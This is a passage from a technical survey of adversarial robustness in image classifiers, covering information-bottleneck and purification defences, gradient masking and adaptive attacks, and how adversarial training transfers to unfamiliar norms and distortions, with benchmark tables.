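I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first part rewards a code that predicts the label. The second penalises everything the code retains about the input, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A perfect solution would keep only what bears on the label, which is almost exactly what removing nuisance variables means.

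Neither quantity is practical to compute for a deep network, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) used bounds on them in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. Their network adds random noise to the code, and the training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus β times a measure of how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. They reported that this network resisted attacks better than networks trained with other forms of regularisation.

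Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) later reported less favourable results in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They ran a range of white-box ℓ∞ attacks, concluded that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence, and attributed earlier results partly to gradient masking. Alemi co-wrote the paper, so the criticism didn't come only from rivals.

The objective also has a weakness that better training wouldn't fix, because mutual information doesn't depend on how large a change an attacker needs. Suppose one input feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, while another is either +0.01 or −0.01 and matches it 95% of the time. The first carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and the second carries 0.71, and each takes one bit to store. A bottleneck with room for one bit will therefore keep the second feature, which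 an attacker can reverse with a change of 0.02.

### Surveys of broken defences

Many of these failures involved gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined the 13 defence papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and tested the nine that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a proof. Seven depended on gradient masking. New attacks reduced six of them to about 0% accuracy and partly broke the seventh. The other two used adversarial training.

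*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three forms of masking that Athalye and colleagues found. Attackers have a way around each:

- Gradients shatter when the defence includes a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding. An attacker can run the step as usual but treat it as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
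- Gradients become random when the defence adds noise or transforms the image at random. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- Gradients vanish or explode when the defence passes its output through the same network many times. An attacker can look for a shortcut around the loop or compute the exact gradient at greater cost.

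Defences that remove nuisance variables usually discard information through one of these operations, so they are especially prone to masking and their first tests tend to be the least reliable. Feature squeezing rounds the pixels, bottleneck networks add noise, and the purifiers described below run long loops.

Designers later began to attack their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke 13 more defences from leading conferences, whose designers had tried to run adaptive attacks on them. The group chose the 13 as instructive cases, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would fail.

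Checking for signs of gradient masking can't replace such work. Researchers often look for five signs, such as a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add noise inside the network and showed that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still depend on masking.

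### Purification with autoencoders and generators

Purification uses a model of normal data to clean each image before the classifier receives it. The designer needs no attack examples and can usually leave the classifier unchanged.

MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, cleans images with autoencoders trained to reproduce normal images. It can choose an autoencoder at random from a collection, so that an attacker doesn't know which one will process the image. In its first tests, it resisted attackers who knew the design but not the weights. Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year. Rouhani and colleagues report that, against such an attack, MagNet stopped 1% of attempts and forced the attacker to make changes about 37% larger than for an undefended network.

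Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the autoencoder with a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. For an input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. If the generator produces only normal images, the closest one should lack the perturbation.

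In the first tests, Defense-GAN raised one MNIST classifier's accuracy from 21.7% to 98.8% under a white-box FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, the same kind of classifier with Defense-GAN had 87.9% accuracy under white-box FGSM. But its accuracy was only 58.6% or 47.9%, depending on the substitute, when the examples came from a black-box attacker's substitute network. The white-box attack must therefore have missed many examples that worked.

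Samangouei and colleagues saw an advantage in forcing an attacker to trace the gradient through all 200 steps of the search. Defense-GAN was the defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, reducing its accuracy on MNIST to 55%. They also found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so part of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy comes from imperfections in the search.

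### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate more varied and realistic images than earlier generators, and they have largely replaced them in this work. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It works as follows:

1. Mix the input x with random noise n to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, where a is a number between 0 and 1.
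2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise should mask the perturbation but leave the main shapes visible. If a = 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a typical size of 0.32, about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows on that scale. Some of the perturbation survives if there is too little noise, but too much noise means the model has to generate missing parts of the picture and may change what it shows.

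DiffPure is hard to test because it is random and runs a long loop of denoising steps. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reported much lower accuracy than the original DiffPure paper had. It recommended using PGD with 200 steps and averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step, which takes 4,000 passes through the purifier per image. Later work also computes the exact gradient through all the denoising steps, whereas earlier tests often approximated it to save memory.

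The table shows how much DiffPure's score on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. All four tests allow ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The third figure is the original one, as Lin and colleagues list it. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the other three.

| Attack | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, without knowledge of the purifier | 28-layer wide residual network | 89.15% | 89.15% |
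| BPDA with averaged gradients | 28-layer wide residual network | 89.20% | 78.53% |
| AutoAttack, in the original tests | 28-layer wide residual network | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| PGD with exact, averaged gradients | 70-layer wide residual network | 92.50% | 42.20% |

The classifier in the last row is larger, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, since it is also more accurate on clean images. In 2022, DiffPure seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks. The newer figure is below the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' original network, although the 44.04% was measured with AutoAttack. DiffPure still protects far better than no defence, because an undefended network would score close to zero.

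### Does purification transfer better to other norms?

There is no obvious reason why a purifier that has never been trained on a particular attack would work better against one norm than another. Lin and colleagues argue that purification therefore handles unfamiliar norms better than adversarial training does, while adversarial training holds up better against different attacks within one norm. Their main evidence is a comparison on CIFAR-10 that uses AutoAttack throughout. Dou and colleagues later used exact gradients to attack DiffPure with the same type of classifier and at the same budgets, so their results, shown in the last row, can be compared with Lin and colleagues' results.

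| Defence, with a 50-layer residual network | Attack | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ2, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in ℓ∞ | AutoAttack | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| Adversarial training in ℓ2 | AutoAttack | 39.5% | 47.8% |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| DiffPure | PGD with exact, averaged gradients | 38.0% | 54.7% |

Under AutoAttack, DiffPure is well ahead of the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks in both norms. Under the stronger attack, it falls 11 percentage points behind that network in ℓ∞ but stays 35 points ahead in ℓ2. This supports the claim about unfamiliar norms, since the network was not trained on ℓ2 attacks.

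The comparison with ℓ2 training is much closer. DiffPure is about 7 points ahead in ℓ2 and slightly behind in ℓ∞, a norm that neither defence had been trained for. Both groups tested on only 512 randomly chosen images, so each figure could be off by about four points by chance. A designer who can choose which norm to train on may therefore gain little from DiffPure. The adversarially trained networks in the table also perform well below today's best.

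Both groups were promoting their own purifiers. Lin and colleagues shrink the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, which turns the perturbation into something closer to ordinary noise. They then rebuild the image from coarse to fine while keeping it close to the coarser version. The method needs no training data. With a 50-layer residual network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.2% in ℓ∞ and 67.0% in ℓ2. With a 28-layer wide residual network, the ℓ∞ figure was only 55.3%, which suggests that much of the result depends on the classifier used with the purifier.

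Dou and colleagues hide parts of the image and have a model fill them in from the rest. Even a faint perturbation makes the model worse at this, so the defence changes the pixels in small steps until the model's predictions improve. It uses the same steps as PGD, but to lower a loss instead of raising it. Against a PGD attack with exact, averaged gradients, the best version kept 62.1% accuracy in ℓ∞, 73.6% in ℓ2 and 65.1% in ℓ1, compared with 42.2%, 60.8% and 44.3% for DiffPure.

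However, Dou and colleagues had fine-tuned that version for ℓ∞ attacks, so it is partly a supervised defence. Without fine-tuning, it scored 50.6% against ℓ∞ attacks and 64.5% against ℓ2 attacks. In their comparison with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their method scored 75.8% and the best adversarially trained network scored 63.4%, but they used AutoAttack, which they say tends to overestimate diffusion defences. Under the stronger attack, their method's score falls below 63.4%. All these results come from the group itself, and the history of DiffPure suggests that an outside attacker might lower them further.

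Purifiers are also slow and depend on their training data. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network took 0.002 seconds to process a CIFAR-10 image, while diffusion purification took 1.49 seconds and their own method took 12.39. When they used a diffusion model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to purify images from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy on unattacked images was only 38.1%, compared with 81.9% for an ordinary network with no purifier. The model had redrawn unfamiliar objects as members of the classes in its training data, in effect treating the features that distinguished the new classes as nuisance variation.

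### Redundancy modules

The San Diego group's redundancy modules check for abnormal inputs instead of repairing them. Each module is a copy of the classifier, retrained so that its internal features cluster around one centre per class. An extra training loss pulls an image's features towards the centre of the correct class, pushes them away from the other centres and keeps all the centres at length 1. The module flags an input that lies too far from the centre of its predicted class. The designer sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of clean images, such as 5%, falls outside it.

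A single module would be easy to attack, so Rouhani and colleagues trained a chain of them. For each module, they computed the gradient that moves an image's features away from the correct centre, altered the image along that gradient, and trained the next module on the result. If an input fools one module, another should then flag it. This training weakens the claim that the defence uses no attack examples, because the altered images simulate an attack on the previous module.

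In black-box tests, 16 modules separated adversarial MNIST digits from clean ones almost perfectly. The group then ran an adaptive attack by Carlini and Wagner that had to fool the classifier and all the modules at once.

| Cut-off | Modules | Attacks stopped | Clean images flagged | Length of the change, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 1.04 |
| 1% | 16 | 66% | 8.4% | 1.38 |
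| 5% | 1 | 46% | 6.9% | 1.09 |
| 5% | 8 | 81% | 21.9% | 1.63 |
| 5% | 16 | 84% | 27.6% | 1.57 |

The strongest setting stopped 84% of attacks but flagged more than a quarter of clean digits. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs were attacks, the defence would catch 84 of them and raise about 2,730 false alarms on the 9,900 clean digits, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. Each module also takes as much computation as the classifier.

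The group left out a further set of detectors that check small patches of the raw image, because they have no usable gradient. This favoured the attacker, since those detectors might have caught some of the more heavily altered digits. But MNIST is an easy dataset for this kind of defence because its digits form tight clusters. Even in the black-box tests, detection was weaker on CIFAR-10 and weaker still on ImageNet, where the group used a single module.

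The group published its code and invited others to attack it, but the figures above come from its own tests. Without a comparable result from an outside attacker, 84% is best treated as an upper limit.

### Features that known attacks have in common

Attack-invariant features combine the two approaches by using examples of known attacks to learn what to discard. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, an encoder compresses each adversarial image into a code. A second network learns to identify the attack from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent this. A decoder then rebuilds the clean image from the code. Another part of the loss pushes the codes for every attack towards the same bell-shaped distribution, in the hope that codes for unfamiliar attacks will also follow it.

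One version was trained only on targeted and untargeted PGD. On CIFAR-10, a spatial attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values succeeded against it 36.8% of the time, compared with 44.9% for a network trained adversarially on PGD. An attack that changes only a few pixels succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 44.6%. The method therefore gave some protection against kinds of change it had not been trained on.

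It is less clear that invariance across attacks is the reason. Two forms of PGD are so similar that removing the differences between them should remove little else. A second version was trained on PGD and a less similar attack that minimises the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. If variety among the known attacks mattered, this version should have coped better with the unfamiliar ones, but it did slightly worse against both attacks mentioned above.

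### Are fragile features nuisance variables?

All these defences assume that adversarial perturbations are variation that doesn't help predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a network assigned it to another class chosen at random, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set was full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats.

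They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It classified about 63% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The new network can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the class. These patterns help to predict the correct label, although people don't notice them.

If so, such patterns are not nuisance variables in the San Diego group's sense, because they add useful information. An information bottleneck should therefore keep them, as in the example of the feature worth 0.71 bits. A purifier that models normal images accurately should also reproduce them. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary denoising methods fail because adversarial perturbations behave more like features than like noise.

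Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled a network without containing any fragile but predictive features. New networks trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Removing all such features would therefore leave some attacks possible, and would probably lower accuracy on clean images too.

A designer could instead define a nuisance variable as anything that people ignore when they name an object. This definition fits the purpose of most image classifiers better, but nobody can write it as a formula or measure it in bits. In practice, designers approximate it with a perturbation set, and treat a feature as a nuisance if an attacker can reverse it within a certain norm and budget. They must then decide which attacks to expect, and unsupervised defences were attractive mainly because they avoided that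 decision.

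## How well does adversarial training hold up against attacks it was not trained on?

Adversarial training protects a network against one set of perturbations, but an attacker can use a different set. How much protection carries over depends on how the new attack differs from the one used in training. When the attacks differ only in norm, simple geometry gives some predictions.

### What the shapes of the perturbation sets predict

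Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, over three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network trained on such changes may therefore resist the usual ℓ2 attack as well, but their greater length doesn't guarantee it.

The ℓ2 attacker, however, can concentrate the change on a few values. A change of ℓ2 length 0.5 moves each value by only 2.3/255 when spread evenly over the whole image, which is well within the ℓ∞ limit. When spread evenly over 100 values, it moves each by about 13/255, which breaks the limit. An evenly spread change of this length breaks the limit whenever it involves fewer than 254 values.

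The attacker gains from concentrating the change only if the network depends heavily on a few values. If just 100 values affect the loss, all equally, the ℓ2 attacker raises the loss 1.6 times as much as the ℓ∞ attacker, to first order. If all 3,072 values matter equally, the ℓ∞ attacker raises it 3.5 times as much as the ℓ2 attacker.

For an image with n values, an ℓ2 set with budget r contains every ℓ∞ change of up to r/√n, so training on ℓ2 attacks with a large budget should transfer well to ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ set with budget ε contains every ℓ2 change only up to length ε, which is tiny, so training on ℓ∞ attacks should leave a model vulnerable to large changes to a few values. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the ℓ2 set contains every ℓ∞ change only up to 2.3/255, which is below the ℓ∞ budget, so neither set contains the other.

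### A new algorithm in the same perturbation set

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, a report on a 2017 contest organised by Google Brain, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) distinguished two ways adversarial training can overfit. A network may resist only the algorithm that generated its training examples, or only perturbations from the set that the algorithm searched. They thought that starting the attack from a random point had solved the first problem, at least on small datasets, but that the second remained.

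Later tests of PGD training support them on the first point. In the 2023 revision of their 2019 paper *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues compared three attacks: PGD; APGD, a version from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size; and APGD combined with a form of it that aims at particular wrong classes. The targets included a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels or adversarial examples.

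| Network | ℓ∞ budget of the attack | PGD | APGD | APGD with targeted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2/255 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 38.9% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 23.9% | 22.6% | 18.4% |
| DINOv2, large version | 2/255 | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, large version | 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
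| DINOv2, large version | 8/255 | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The better search lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by three to six percentage points, while DINOv2 lost all of its accuracy. Quadrupling the budget had barely lowered DINOv2's accuracy under PGD, which suggests that PGD was failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

An attack can also have the same norm and budget as the training attack but a different goal. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, left DINOv2's weights unchanged and trained ten extra inputs, which the defender keeps secret. The training attack distorted the model's internal features, while one test used an attack designed to cause misclassification, also within 8/255. The extra inputs raised the largest model's accuracy under this attack from 0.3% to 63.1%. But the attacker computed the perturbations without the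 secret inputs, so the test was not adaptive and the 63.1% may be far too high.

### A larger budget

In the 2019 version of the benchmark paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues tested networks over a wide range of budgets. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes, drawing the budget for each attack at random between zero and a maximum. They then attacked each network at six budgets and computed a score:

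score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 means the network did as well as networks trained specifically to resist the attack. Dividing by the best known accuracies also makes scores for hard and easy attacks comparable. For ℓ∞, the six budgets ran from 1/255 to 32/255. The ℓ2 budgets in the table are converted to pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks had trained on.

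| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, up to 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, up to 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
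| ℓ2, up to 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, up to 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The network trained on perturbations up to 4/255 scored 72.1 on a test with perturbations up to eight times that size. Some protection probably extends beyond the training budget, although the score also includes the smaller perturbations it had trained on. The network trained up to 1/255 scored much lower, at 46.4, but training barely reduced its clean accuracy.

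An adversarially trained network loses accuracy as attacks grow stronger even within its training budget, rather than staying fully robust there and collapsing just outside it. The accuracy of Kaufmann and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 43.6% at 2/255 to 18.4% at 8/255, the budget it was trained for. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure of sudden collapses that divides the change in accuracy between two attacks by the difference in their difficulty, and takes the largest value among attacks of similar difficulty. This value would be very high for a network trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 that did much worse at 0.51.

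### A new norm

In the table, the scores against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks rise together at first. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations up to 4/255 raises the ℓ2 score from 17.2 to 73.6, about as high as the ℓ∞ score. Going from 4/255 to 16/255 raises the ℓ∞ score by another 17 points but lowers the ℓ2 score by almost 14, and at 32/255 the ℓ2 score is down to 41.9. A designer who tested only against ℓ∞ attacks would think the network trained up to 16/255 was the best of the group.

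Training on ℓ2 attacks transfers to ℓ∞ attacks much better than the reverse. The network trained on ℓ2 perturbations up to 9.4 loses about 9 points of accuracy when the attacker switches to ℓ∞, while the network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations up to 16/255 loses 29 points when the attacker switches to ℓ2. The two networks have similar clean accuracies.

This asymmetry is consistent with the geometry of the two perturbation sets. ResNet-50 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values each. At this size, an ℓ2 budget of 9.4 allows every ℓ∞ change of up to about 6/255, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 allows every ℓ2 change only up to a length of 0.06. The advantage of ℓ2 training therefore depends partly on the large ℓ2 budgets in this experiment and might not appear at the smaller budgets common on CIFAR-10.

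*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by the same group, reached a similar conclusion without combining budgets into one score. It compared five ℓ2 budgets with five ℓ∞ budgets. Training in ℓ2 gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks than training in ℓ∞, but higher accuracy against every other type tested, including ℓ1.

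On CIFAR-10, switching norms can reduce accuracy severely. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 19.2% against ℓ2 changes of up to 1. An attack with that budget can change up to about 1,000 values by more than 8/255 each, far more values than an attack with the usual budget of 0.5 can.

### Changes that no norm describes well

Budgets are hardest to compare when the attacks change an image in different ways. No size of warp naturally corresponds to a pixel change of 8/255, and a badly chosen budget can make an attack look harmless or unstoppable. In their study of transfer, Kang and colleagues used two rules to set the range of budgets for each attack. At the smallest budget, a network trained on the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy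 of a network trained on it or produce images that confuse people.

Researchers ran 32 attacks of five types (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic and JPEG) against adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The elastic attack warps the image by shifting pixels along a smooth field. The JPEG attack changes the frequency values that the JPEG format uses to store a picture. Training on the elastic attack transferred poorly to the other types. Training with larger warps generally made the network more robust to large warps but less robust to all the other attacks.

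Some conflict between robustness to different attacks may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) analyses a simple two-class problem in which one pixel carries a strong signal about the class and many others carry weak ones. It proves that robustness to shifts of the image and robustness to small ℓ∞ changes are almost mutually exclusive in this problem. An attacker who can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong pixel to any of 49 positions, hiding it among the other pixels. A model can resist this by ignoring those positions and relying on the weak signals, but small ℓ∞ changes can reverse those signals. Relying on the strong pixel protects against ℓ∞ changes but leaves the model vulnerable to shifts. Real images have many strong signals, so the conflict may be less severe for them.

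Kang and colleagues then built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that measures how well a defence copes with attacks its designer did not foresee. Their example is advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained on last year's adverts. The six attacks are ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor, which adds striped noise. The ℓ1 attack uses a new norm, while the other five make changes that pixel norms describe badly, so the average score combines attacks that differ in how new they are to the defence.

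To match the attacks in difficulty, the group first measured the accuracy adversarial training could reach against each attack at many budgets. For each attack, they then chose the six budgets whose accuracies were closest to those for ℓ∞; Gabor noise had ten candidates. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it requires training a series of networks on every attack, but its calibration is the most careful of any of these studies.

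ℓ∞ training raised the average from 14.0 to at most 42.3, and the average fell when the training budget went above 8/255. ℓ2 training raised it to 50.7 and helped with every attack except fog. Adversarial training therefore gives real protection against unfamiliar changes, but networks trained on each attack scored above 80 and often above 90. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together brought the average only to 50.9.

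The 2023 revision, which also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, is a harder test. Kaufmann and colleagues chose eight main attacks, none of which is limited by an ordinary pixel norm. One overlays a wood-grain pattern, another shifts the colours in horizontal bars, and a third draws coloured polygons over the picture. In each attack, PGD adjusts hidden settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes when adding snow. A model's score is its average accuracy across the eight attacks at medium distortion.

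They did not make the attacks equally difficult, but they did ask people to label the attacked images. People's accuracy fell only from 95.4% on clean images to an average of 91.2% on attacked ones. It fell to 80.2% under glitch, an attack that shifts colours, so some of a network's errors there may occur because the images are harder even for people to recognise. The table shows results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The last column is for a newer and larger network with no adversarial training.

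| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 87.3% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 39.1% |
| Wood grain | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 34.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 15.5% |
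| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 23.1% |
| Average of the eight attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 19.2% |

Adversarial training helps ResNet-50 against almost every attack, but the network still performs poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher average, but that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞ network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2 network 10.2%.

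ConvNeXt-V2-large does better on average than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, although an ordinary ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. Better architecture and pretraining evidently help with some changes that ℓ∞ training barely improves robustness to, such as polygons and Gabor noise. Adversarial training is still useful with a better architecture. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million weights averaged 9.7% on the benchmark, while a ConvNeXt-base network of about the same size averaged 22.3% after training on ℓ∞ attacks.

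DINOv2 had the highest average in the main comparison, at 27.7%. But all eight attacks in that comparison use PGD to search, and DINOv2's apparent resistance to PGD in ℓ∞ disappeared under APGD, so a better search might lower its score here too.

### Common corruptions

Fog, noise and blur also occur without an attacker. Researchers usually measure their effect with ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test images with standard corruptions at fixed strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues compared results on ImageNet-C with results on two versions of their own eight distortions, one applied at random and the other optimised to fool the network. Higher error scores in the last column are worse.

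| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | Random distortions | Optimised distortions | ImageNet-C error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% | 76.7 |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% | 85.1 |
| ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% | 89.0 |

Adversarial training made the network more accurate under deliberate distortions but less accurate under random ones, mainly because it lowered accuracy on clean images. Random distortions reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 21 percentage points and the ℓ2 network's by only 13, but the ℓ2 network started 20 points lower. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice for a system that will face bad weather but no attackers. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, lowered the ImageNet-C error score to 65.7.

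The average also hides differences between corruptions. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training helps with noise and many kinds of blur but makes networks less robust to fog and low contrast. They explained this by spatial frequency. Noise mostly affects fine detail, which an adversarially trained network relies on less. It relies more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. This agrees with the results for the optimised attacks in ImageNet-UA, where fog was the only attack that ℓ2 training did not help with.

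### Inputs far from the training data

An attack can also succeed with the kind of perturbation used in training if the image is unlike the training images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Huan Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable on test images further from the training images, as measured in the network's internal features. They called regions with few training images blind spots.

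On MNIST, an attacker can reach regions that adversarial training did not cover by rescaling the pixel values. Multiplying every value by 0.7 and adding 0.15, for example, turns black into dark grey and white into light grey. A person can still read the digit easily, and the network may still classify it correctly. The attacker then searches for a small ℓ∞ change to the grey digit that makes the network misclassify it.

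The norm and budget of this second step can be the same as in training, so none of the four degrees of novelty describes the attack well. The final image is far from the original digit but close to the grey one. Adversarial training enforces robustness only around the images it uses, and with larger or more varied datasets, more valid images lie far from any of them. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training had no stabilising effect around images of pure noise, which is an extreme case of the same limit, although no user would expect a correct label for such images.

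### Have better scores on the trained norm carried over?

Improvements from better data or a better network seem to carry over to other attacks, while those from fitting one norm more closely do not. The clearest evidence that closer fitting does not carry over is the 2019 benchmark, where ℓ∞ scores rose and ℓ2 scores fell. Kaufmann and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the benefit of better data does. A wide residual network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 averaged 37.3% on their unforeseen attacks, while the same architecture trained at the same budget on 50 million synthetic images averaged 51.5%, although the two networks may have differed in other details of training. Synthetic images have also produced much of the recent progress in ℓ∞ robustness, so that progress has probably helped against other attacks.

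*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) has the broadest recent evidence. The study trained every network on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, then tested it on 11 common corruptions and against AutoAttack with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1. These budgets are standard but not matched in difficulty. An ℓ1 budget of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 pixels from black to white.

Across 80 combinations of pretrained network and training loss, accuracies on the different tests were strongly correlated (average rank correlation about 0.80, with 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones). On two of the six datasets, the best combination kept more than 80% accuracy on every test. With 50 passes through the training data, convolutional networks pretrained in the ordinary way gave the best results, and the best adversarially pretrained network ranked ninth.

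The correlation overstates how far robustness transfers. The average includes accuracy on clean images and on the trained norm. It also uses the absolute value of each correlation, so a strong negative correlation between two attacks would raise it as much as a strong positive one. A better pretrained network also tends to do better on every test, so two networks can rank in the same order under all the attacks even if both lose most of their accuracy when the norm changes.

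Defended networks' results against the attack they handle worst are much less encouraging than their averages across attacks. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended networks, including some built to resist several attacks, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. To make the types comparable, they divided a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training had achieved against the same attack. A network with 45% accuracy scores 75 if that best accuracy was 60%.

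The averages had improved, but every network did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. An attacker who can choose from the 180 attacks will therefore find one that works. The worst case depends heavily on the strongest attacks in the list, so it doesn't show that every unfamiliar attack would succeed. Dai and colleagues also warn that methods known to improve robustness against a single attack do not always improve it against many. Their tests predate the current leader on RobustBench, but that model's score covers only one norm at one perturbation budget.

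## Can training on more kinds of perturbation cover the unseen ones?

Adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations used in training, so an obvious remedy is to train on more kinds. This works for the attacks in the mix, although the network is usually weaker against each one than a network trained on that attack alone. Attacks outside the mix are harder to cover. Training on several norms helps a good deal against new attacks that resemble the training attacks, but much less against others.

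### Ways of combining attacks

Suppose a designer expects ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, each with its own budget. An attacker may pick a change from any of the three perturbation sets, and PGD has no simple way to search all three at once. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh run a separate attack for each norm p and combine the results in one of two ways. The training loss for an image x with label y is either the average

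(1/3) Σₚ [ max over δ in Δₚ of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

or the maximum

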